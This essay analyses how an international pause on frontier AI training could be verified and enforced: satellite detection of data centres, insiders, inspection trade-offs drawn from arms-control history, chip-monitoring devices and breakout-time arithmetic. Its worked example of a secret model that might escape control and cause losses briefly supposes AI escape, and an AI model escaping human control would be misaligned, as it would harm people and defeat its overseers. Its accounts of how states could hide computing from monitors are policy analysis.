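Large AI data centres are easy to see from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied sites in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee. Images with a resolution of 50 centimetres can show cooling towers, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. A series of images also shows the progress of construction, and at both sites the images contradicted some of what companies had announced.

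FAS focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller sites may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack these features. Even at a large site, the substation or some of the cooling equipment may be indoors, and satellites cannot count or identify chips through a roof. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that these limits make satellite images a poor guide to computing power. FAS answers that the images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating a site's capacity.

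Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection lower, at about 10 MW. They also report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so this figure doesn't mean that satellites miss the other 85%. But Epoch AI also used building permits and company documents, which a secret project would not publish.

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a 10 MW data centre gives off about 10 MW of heat. The Landsat satellites measure heat in squares 100 metres across. Spread over one such square, 10 MW comes to 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunlight. But air and water carry much of that heat away before it warms the roof. Steelworks and power stations are hot too. Thermal images are therefore more useful for showing whether a known building has started or stopped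 operating than for finding an unknown one.

Electricity records could narrow the search. A 10 MW site uses about as much power as 8,000 American homes, which a local grid operator would notice. But that is less than a hundred-thousandth of China's average consumption, so national statistics would not reveal the site. A state could also order the grid operator to keep quiet or power the site with its own generators.

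Power capacity is also a useful check on sales records. In the Supermicro case, a company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald notes that these would have needed over 100 MW of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand had a few hundred MW. The company would therefore have needed a large share of the country's capacity, unless the servers were going somewhere else.

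### People who know

Every hidden data centre needs people to build it, run it and use its results. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower schemes need no new technology, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

To use invented numbers, if each of 200 insiders independently has a 1% chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 insiders, it is 18%. It is also 18% with 200 insiders if fear or loyalty reduces each person's chance to 0.1%.

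The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it existed, but learned its scale only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been expanding for more than fifteen years.

Interviews can reveal where employees' accounts contradict the records. However, a witness whose family lives under the suspected government may be afraid to speak. In early 2003 many Iraqi scientists refused to see UN inspectors without an official or a tape recorder in the room. Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme by then, so their refusal was poor evidence of guilt. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

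Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden site without the other state's consent. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The plant was not yet operating. Agencies can also intercept communications, but they may be unable to show their evidence without exposing how they got it, so other governments would have to trust them without seeing it.

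Private investigators sometimes find much smaller traces. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, had identified 32 banned Nvidia chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Monitoring software on the machines was visible from the internet. Lava couldn't determine where the chips were, and it would probably have found nothing if the operator had secured the software.

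### Training across several sites

Searching for large buildings works best if a large training run has to take place in a single one. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model, across several data centres with fast links between them. Other developers have since trained smaller models over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100 chips spread over three continents. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described training a model with 72 billion parameters in a similar way.

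A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. INTELLECT-1 was trained on about one trillion tokens and Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion, so they took roughly 6 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ operations, respectively. The larger run used about half the compute limit in MIRI's draft, but only 1/200 of 10²⁶ operations. Training over the internet has therefore come close to the strictest proposed limit, but it has not been shown to produce a frontier model.

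Spreading the work makes each building less conspicuous. If 10,000 chips move from one site to twenty, each site needs about 0.5 MW instead of 10 MW, far below the size that satellites reliably detect. But the total number of chips does not fall, and it may have to rise because slow connections between sites leave chips idle part of the time. More sites also mean more deliveries, more staff and regular traffic between the buildings. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite evidence much more than it weakens chip accounting. Inspectors also could not safely ignore small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

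### What a flagged building means

Suppose intelligence analysts have a list of 1,000 suspected sites, of which 50 are violations. A search flags 80% of the violations but also wrongly flags 10% of the innocent sites. It therefore flags 40 violations and 95 innocent sites, so only about 30% of the 135 flagged sites are violations.

A second search that is equally accurate, and makes its mistakes independently, changes the result considerably.

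| Group | Violations | Innocent sites | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected sites | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by the first search | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged by both searches | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Flagged by the first but not the second | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |
| Not flagged by the first search | 10 | 855 | 1% |

A government that publicly accused the owner of every site flagged by the first search would be wrong seven times out of ten. But a 30% chance of a violation is six times the chance before the search, so ignoring the flags would be careless. The sensible response is to collect more evidence, for example by ordering new satellite images, comparing each site's power supply with its stated purpose, checking who had bought chips nearby, and privately asking the other state for an explanation or a visit. If inspectors could visit all 135 flagged sites, they would find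 40 of the 50 violations.

Even if a flagged site has a 77% chance of being a violation, roughly one flagged site in four will contain no violation. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but a US team that visited in May 1999 found a large, empty tunnel complex. Requiring two flags before acting would also miss 18 of the 50 violations, because at least one of the searches would fail to detect them.

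The second source also has to be independent of the first. A factory with large cooling towers could look like a computing site in both optical and thermal satellite images. If the second search wrongly flagged half of the innocent sites that the first had wrongly flagged, instead of a tenth, only 40% of the sites flagged by both would be violations. Purchase records or an employee's testimony would usually add more than another image. Several agencies may also be repeating claims from the same informant. The American claim in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied mainly on one man, code-named Curveball, whose story was false.

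The 5% in this example is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 0.5% of the suspected sites were violations, a flag from the first search would be right about 4% of the time. The share of violations could realistically be that low if analysts looked for small sites, because they would have to include many more ordinary buildings on the list.

### Whether a state could hide for long

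Optimists point to the size of frontier computing. The United Nations lists detectability as one of the main reasons to base verification on computing power, because large-scale AI development needs chips and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 29 MW, and the largest new sites are approaching or passing a gigawatt. To compete with those sites in secret, a state would have to hide a construction project, a power supply and hundreds of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Diverting hundreds of thousands of chips would therefore leave a noticeable gap in China's known industry.

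Sceptics reply that a violator does not need a site as big as the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, the 29 MW run would need only about 3 MW after two years. A state can also put a secret project on a military base, give it a separate power supply and punish anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about verification in general, but they treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

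The two sides partly have different violations in mind. In an open race, a secret 10 MW site would matter little, because rivals would be training with a hundred times as much power. Under a long pause, the same site could run the most advanced project in the world. The project would be slow because the site is small, but it would have years to work and no declared competitor to overtake it.

The evidence from 2026 supports the optimists about detecting a hidden site that could rival the largest declared ones, but it supports the sceptics about enforcing a ban at 10²⁴ operations. A state could break such a ban in 39 days with 750 H100s, which would draw less than 1 MW. A satellite search is unlikely to find them, so enforcement would depend on chip accounts, informants and luck. Chip accounts would improve over time if states tracked new chips, because the older, untracked ones would fail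 and fall behind. Until tracking starts, every chip sold adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

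## Why states resist inspection

Inspectors who could enter any building at short notice would find hidden chips that satellites miss. Most states have agreed in principle to such inspections for chemical weapons, but hardly any state has undergone them unless it had just lost a war, and Iraq obstructed them even when it had no banned weapons left to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states fear an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating could also reveal what an enemy needs to attack or overtake them.

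### How much access is enough

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would both gain from a deal to stop one. Yet they rarely make such deals. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could let its rival watch closely enough to catch any cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that this access must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without teaching the inspecting government so much that it would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

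A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 60 from undetected cheating and lose 40 if caught. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating gains 60(1 − *q*) − 40*q* on average, so the state expects to lose by cheating once *q* exceeds 60%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 to the rival. If inspections that thorough gave the rival an advantage worth more than 20, the rival would do better to break the deal.

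| Access | Chance of detection | Rival's advantage from ordinary inspections | Rival's advantage if the state can screen its other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared sites, with notice | 45% | 8 | 2 |
| Inspectors permanently at declared sites | 65% | 25 | 7 |
| Any site at any time | 95% | 60 | 30 |

No level of access under ordinary inspections both detects enough cheating and protects the inspected state's secrets. Visits with notice detect too little, and permanent inspectors learn too much. Permanent inspectors become acceptable if the state can screen its other secrets from them. If satellites and spies alone could detect 60% of cheating, neither side would have to let inspectors in.

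A deal is harder to reach when a state has more to gain from undetected cheating. If that gain were 360, the chance of detection would have to reach 90%. Only allowing inspectors into any site would achieve this, and even with screening, that access would give the rival an advantage of 30. Advanced AI could present this problem if a secretly trained model would give its owner a decisive lead.

However, Coe and Vaynman found that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, no matter how quickly a cheating state could arm. With close enough monitoring, its rival would detect the cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. This is a strong argument for developing inspection methods that reveal little beyond compliance. But the model leaves out false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder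 to sustain. In their online appendix, the main results also hold when both states can arm.

### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors had reason to search both, since the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide.

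Saddam gave a different motive after his capture, saying he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Coe and Vaynman, following the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, reject this explanation. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Recordings from the time are better evidence than an interrogation years later, though Saddam could have had both fears.

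A state may refuse inspection to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain, France and the United States considered limits on armies, aircraft and ships, but agreed only on ships. The ship limits did not require inspectors because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required them, and in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen.

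In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty used a narrower method, in which inspectors stayed outside a missile factory and used a sensor that showed whether missiles leaving the factory were of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Both sides knew this would miss some violations.

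Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Domestic politics can therefore change how dangerous inspection seems. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

The three arms races in Coe and Vaynman's study are important cases because they account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. That figure does not measure the share of possible deals that fear of inspection prevented. The evidence that this fear prevented deals is strongest where officials privately gave it as their reason, as in London and Baghdad.

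### Technology with civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses. They asked how easily an observer could tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy used each technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

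States have managed to limit technologies that have only one of these two problems. Civilian and military nuclear plants look much alike, but they are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so governments could accept intrusive inspections. Ships are widely used, but battleships are easy to tell apart from freighters. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of the two problems a "dead zone". They place five technologies there, including drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites and biotechnology. Of the five, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no inspectors.

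The talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 show how both problems can block a deal. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Soviet negotiators therefore wanted to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans refused but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but a 1984 US government report warned that they could reveal military and commercial secrets.

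Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail because only a system's inner workings might show its purpose, and the same algorithms may run in many weapons and products. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, though governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

This forecast does not settle the prospects for a pause. Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude AI and components such as microprocessors, so they are extrapolating from other technologies. They are also considering limits on military uses. Inspectors enforcing a cap on all training above a threshold would need to determine only how much computing a developer had used, not whether the model was military or civilian.

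Coe and Vaynman argue that in the 1920s a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones. It would also have deprived the economy of lorries and tractors. A cap on frontier training would do less economic damage, because existing models could stay in use. But inspecting a data centre that serves banks, hospitals and an army would still expose all of them to the inspector.

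### What an inspector of AI could take away

The risk depends on what the inspectors ask to see.

| Item | Why inspectors might want it | What a rival could do with it | A narrower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To test the model | Run or modify a copy | Test the model on a sealed machine that reports a pass or a fail |
| Training methods | To repeat part of a training run | Build a similar model more cheaply | Repeat it on a cluster that the operator's files can't leave |
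| Chip designs | To find hidden functions that falsify records | Copy the chip or find flaws to attack | Use sensors outside the chip |
| Data-centre locations | To count chips | Plan sabotage or a military strike | Reveal only an approximate location |
| Customers' data | To rule out training disguised as customers' work | Spy on companies and individuals | Examine random samples on a sealed machine |
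| Military projects | To close a loophole | Learn about plans and weaknesses | Count the chips without seeing their work |

Model weights are the most dangerous item to expose because a spy who copies them has the model itself, whereas an inspector who photographs a missile still needs someone to build one. Training methods are nearly as sensitive because an engineer can remember a good idea after returning home, and a treaty cannot undo that.

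A state gives up little by revealing the location of its largest data centres, since satellites already show them. Revealing a small military site is riskier, particularly if the rival might one day bomb it. A chip that reported only its approximate location would keep the address secret, but inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the reported location was correct.

Inspection of chip designs raises different fears in the United States and China. An American designer would worry that its designs might be copied. Huawei would also worry that inspectors might identify the foreign suppliers its factories depend on, which the US government could then try to cut off. Inspections could also expose the data of customers in other countries. A German hospital that rents computing from an American company, for example, has not agreed to let Chinese inspectors examine even a small sample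 of its records.

For military projects, governments could copy part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that states may have to accept such gaps to reach a deal, and that a deal can last despite some of them. An AI agreement could likewise let each army keep a fixed number of uninspected chips.

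Whether such an exemption would be safe depends on the limit on computing operations. With 750 exempt H100 chips, an army could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations within weeks, but it would need more than ten years to exceed 10²⁶. The exemption would therefore do little to weaken the higher limit, at least until algorithms improved. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the army had no other chips.

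The two governments would face different risks from inspection. American companies lead in frontier AI, so they have more to lose from stolen weights and methods. China's government is more secretive, so inspections could reveal more about it. Coe and Vaynman found the same difference in the Cold War, when the more open United States favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

### Three treaties compared

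New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention is also a complete ban, but nobody inspects compliance with it.

| Treaty | What inspectors could see | What they could not see | What came to light |
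|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Missiles and bombers at declared bases, and the number of warheads on a chosen missile | Warhead designs; warheads in storage | No large violation while inspections continued |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stockpiles and the destruction of them; a selection of chemical plants | Undeclared sites, unless a state invited them or another state demanded an inspection | Destruction of all declared stockpiles; undeclared weapons in Syria |
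| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Everything | A vast Soviet programme, mainly through defectors |

### New START

The treaty capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it to show how many warheads it carried. Covers hid the warheads' shape, so inspectors could check the declared number without learning the design.

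The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, including some about missiles they had moved or destroyed. They still had disputes, including Russia's complaint that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits.

Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The US State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but the department could not be sure. Satellites can count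 missile silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside.

New START expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. By August the two governments were not discussing the matter, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, The Korea Times reported (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

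Unwillingness to accept limits, more than fear of inspectors, explains the lack of a successor nuclear arms treaty. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. China therefore has less reason to accept a limit. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that enforcement matters only once both sides are willing to strike a deal. Likewise, even perfect inspection methods would not bring about an AI pause that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted.

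### Chemical weapons

OPCW inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The inspectors also visit commercial plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets.

For undeclared sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, which any party can demand anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, but rules called managed access let it cover equipment and switch off computers before the inspectors enter. No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish, and the accused state could respond with a demand of its own.

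Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed the declared stockpile and destroyed it under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors then found traces of nerve agents at a military research site where Syria had declared none. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, several times as many as his government had declared.

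The inspections in Syria destroyed most of a large arsenal and revealed gaps in the government's account, but they did not find everything or prevent another attack. Inspectors at declared data centres could similarly remove the largest risk but miss a smaller, hidden project.

### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain took formal charge of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union violated the convention from the day it came into force in 1975, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. The convention was binding but had no means of verification, so for most of that time the world did not know how enormous the violation was.

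In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Researchers reached the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

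Inspectors might not have found the programme quickly, because much of it was in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. But British and American experts visited four of these institutes in January 1991, and although their hosts obstructed them, they saw enough to conclude that the Soviet Union was still working on weapons.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of its biological defence programme and companies. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, American officials thought the protocol would give inspectors too little access to detect cheating but enough to endanger American security.

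Two months later, The New York Times revealed some of what the government might have wanted to protect. American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet bomblet and a small germ plant made from commercial equipment. Officials described both as legal defensive research, but a foreign inspector who found either might have disagreed.

### Checks that answer one question

The factory sensor of 1987 and the warhead covers under New START let inspectors check one fact without seeing others. Researchers hope to do the same for AI. If inspectors rerun 300 segments of a training run on a sealed cluster and take away only a pass or a fail for each, they learn at most 300 bits of information, while a one-terabyte model contains about 8 trillion. The developer's declaration would reveal more, such as how many chips the developer used and for how long.

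Both sides would still have to trust the equipment. The operator would fear that it secretly transmitted data, and the inspectors would fear that the operator had rigged it. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA faced this problem with prototype machines that measured the plutonium in a closed container and showed only a green or red light. They never put the machines into service.

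One way to build trust is to let each side take some of the devices apart. If the inspecting government supplies ten devices, two of which contain hidden transmitters, and the operator picks five at random to dismantle, there is a 22% chance that it picks neither of those two. The method also requires the inspecting government to reveal how the devices work, and the operator's engineers to be able to recognise a transmitter.

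| Method | What it would reveal | Stage | Tested against a capable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has opened or moved equipment | IAEA inspectors use them routinely | Yes, in nuclear plants |
| Logs with digital fingerprints | Whether a record has changed since the operator made it | The mathematics is in everyday use | No public test of whether an AI log is complete |
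| Confidential Computing | The result of a test, but not the model | On sale | No public test; researchers have broken related products |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Designs and laboratory tests | No |
| Sealed devices attached to chips | Whether a chip's memory matches its declared work | Proposal | No |
| Shared sealed cluster | Whether a repeated segment matches the record | Proposal | No |

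Among verification tools, seals and cameras have the longest record. When North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras in December 2002, the agency knew at once, though it could not stop North Korea. In a data centre, the same equipment could show that nobody had removed chips, but not what the chips were computing.

A device attached to each chip could reveal more. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would compare the chip's memory with the declared work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. An operator might object that the equipment could destroy its chips by mistake, or that a rival could find a way to trigger it.

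Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state, and they expect external devices to have the same weakness until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend using several methods at once, along with pilot programmes and red teaming, in which friendly experts try to defeat a device before a government relies on it.

Combining methods could ease the conflict between detection and secrecy, because each method could reveal little on its own. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 78% chance, enough to pass the 60% threshold in the earlier example. But the methods may not be independent. Network taps and power sensors could depend on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a state that broke into the cluster could defeat both.

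Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. That would make an early agreement possible, but only if states accepted the access they have usually resisted. Inspectors would still have to visit suspected hidden sites, because no one would have installed monitoring devices there. Managed access could limit what they learned. The host state could turn off screens and cover papers before inspectors counted the chips and measured the power supply.

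## What follows when a breach is suspected

Inspectors who count more chips at a site than its owner declared have found evidence of a breach, but the other parties are no safer until somebody acts on it. They also have to act before the violator reaches its goal. *Breakout time* is the time a violator needs, once it starts to cheat, to gain an advantage that the others cannot undo. An agreement protects its parties only if

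time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a state hides 30,000 chips and starts a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations. At the speed and utilization used earlier, the run takes about 97 days. If the state needs another 30 days to test the model and put it to use, breakout time is 127 days. Foreign intelligence notices the site after 45 days, before the run is half finished. Governments then take 60 days to agree on what it is, and their response needs another 30 days to have any effect. The total is 135 days, eight days too late.

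Confirmation is the longest step in this example and could easily take longer, because evidence about hidden sites is uncertain and a suspected state can prolong the dispute. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. If an agreement required access within ten days, the accusing side would have either an answer or a violation by the eleventh day, and the total would fall to about 85 days. But under such a rule, states could also be treated as violators when they had other reasons to refuse, as Iraq did in the late 1990s.

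### Timeliness in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA plans its inspections around estimates of how much material a state would need for a bomb and how long it would take to turn that material into bomb parts. Its 2001 glossary of safeguards terms sets a target time for detecting the loss of each kind of material. The 2022 edition keeps the same amounts and conversion times.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Target for detection |
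|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as a pure compound such as oxide | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. It is larger than the smallest amount that can explode because it allows for losses in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argues that anyone judging how well safeguards work needs to understand this.

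For the most dangerous materials, the detection target is longer than the conversion time it is meant to beat. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the metal parts ready about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice. It would still have to assemble the weapon, a step the conversion times leave out. The IAEA also assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built the conversion plant, tested the process and made the other components. Even so, the targets cover only detection and leave no time for diplomats to respond. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA in practice gives more weight to checking quantities than to meeting the deadlines.

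For AI, a significant quantity could be the amount of unexplained computing that might let a state train a prohibited model. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a state with 100,000 hidden chips would need 29 days, so monthly checks would barely be enough to detect the run before it ended. The time needed would depend on the starting material, as it does for uranium. A state that started from a permitted model that already had nine-tenths of the necessary training would need only about three days. A state that had secretly kept a finished model from before the agreement could load it without any further training.

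Two features of AI make such a table harder to maintain. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the amount of computing it lists as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs is fixed by physics. And inspectors who seize a model can't be sure they have every copy, so they may not have removed the danger, as they would have by recovering stolen plutonium.

### What a year's delay means

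One measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, a violation that goes undetected for *m* months gives the violator's models time to improve by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*). With a doubling every four months, a violation found after a year allows an eightfold improvement, so models that could handle a ten-hour task when a pause began could then handle an 80-hour one. A violation found after two months would allow an improvement of only about 1.4 times.

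The factor of eight measures pace and is a poor guide to military advantage. A model that finishes an 80-hour programming job does not make its owner eight times as likely to win a war. Armed forces would have to find a use for it, and the rival might have good defences. A small improvement could matter enormously if it let the violator break into its rival's nuclear command network, but a large one might change nothing if the models still failed at work that armies need done. A hidden project would probably also progress more slowly than the open industry, which keeps adding chips and staff.

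### When cheating does not pay

The earlier inspection example, in which a gain of 60 and a penalty of 40 required a 60% chance of detection, follows a general rule. Let G be what a state gains from cheating that nobody detects, P what it loses if the others catch it, and *q* the chance that they do. A state that weighs only these quantities complies when

*q* > G ÷ (G + P)

To deter a violation, the chance of detection must exceed 50% if the gain equals the penalty, and 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. The IAEA plans its accounting samples around a detection probability of 90% ("high") or 20% ("low"), according to its 2001 glossary. By this formula, the high level would deter a state whose gain was less than nine times the penalty, while the low level would deter a state only if its gain was less than a quarter of the penalty. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more but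 calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

The formula assumes that the breach is detected in time to take the gain away. If the others find out after breakout, the violator keeps the gain G and also incurs the penalty P, so a state complies only if *q*P exceeds G. With a 90% chance of detection, the penalty must then be more than 1.1 times the gain, which is ten times the one-ninth required when detection is early.

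Deterrence also depends on the other parties acting on what they find. If they detect 90% of violations but respond to only half of those, a violator has a 45% chance of being penalized. If a penalized state keeps none of its gain, cheating is then worthwhile on average once the potential gain exceeds about four-fifths of the penalty.

Leaders who believe that the winner of the AI race gains almost everything would see the gain from cheating as far larger than any penalty. If they put it at 99 times the penalty, it would take a 99% chance of timely detection to deter them. Nobody has demonstrated a way to find hidden computing nearly that reliably. These leaders would also expect their rival to make the same calculation, and might cheat mainly because they feared coming second. But a government that expected to lose everything might go to war to stop a violator, which would raise the penalty.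 That risk could deter cheating, but it would also make a false alarm extremely dangerous.

There is some historical reason to doubt that a lead is worth so much. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not keep the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe or prevent it from building a bomb. People who expect superintelligence reply that it could act much faster than any earlier weapon and help its owner stay ahead. Past cases cannot settle who is right, but the amount of verification a pause would need depends on the answer.

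Leaders' beliefs about accidents also affect compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret model would bring its owner a gain of 90 if it stayed under control, but has a 20% chance of escaping and causing a loss of 400. The project has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 400 = −8, so a state that believed these figures would not want it even if nobody was watching. Persuading leaders that a rushed project could ruin their own country might improve compliance as much as better sensors would.

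### The responses open to a treaty party

Scher and Thiergart accept that some states may see a strategic benefit in breaking an AI agreement, but their survey of verification methods does not cover enforcement. Older treaties show what a government can do once it suspects a breach.

The response to a suspected breach usually begins with consultation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites. The United States raised the matter repeatedly and refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and then took the radar down. Consultation worked partly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the next agreement, and partly because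 the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no immediate advantage. That dispute lasted six years, and an AI training run would finish long before then.

Suspension and withdrawal are stronger responses. Under the Vienna Convention, a *material breach* includes violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may then suspend its own obligations or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend its obligations towards the violator. The convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. That is almost as long as the hidden run of 97 days, so an AI treaty would need a much shorter notice period. Suspending or ending the obligations also releases the violator from the limit it was breaking.

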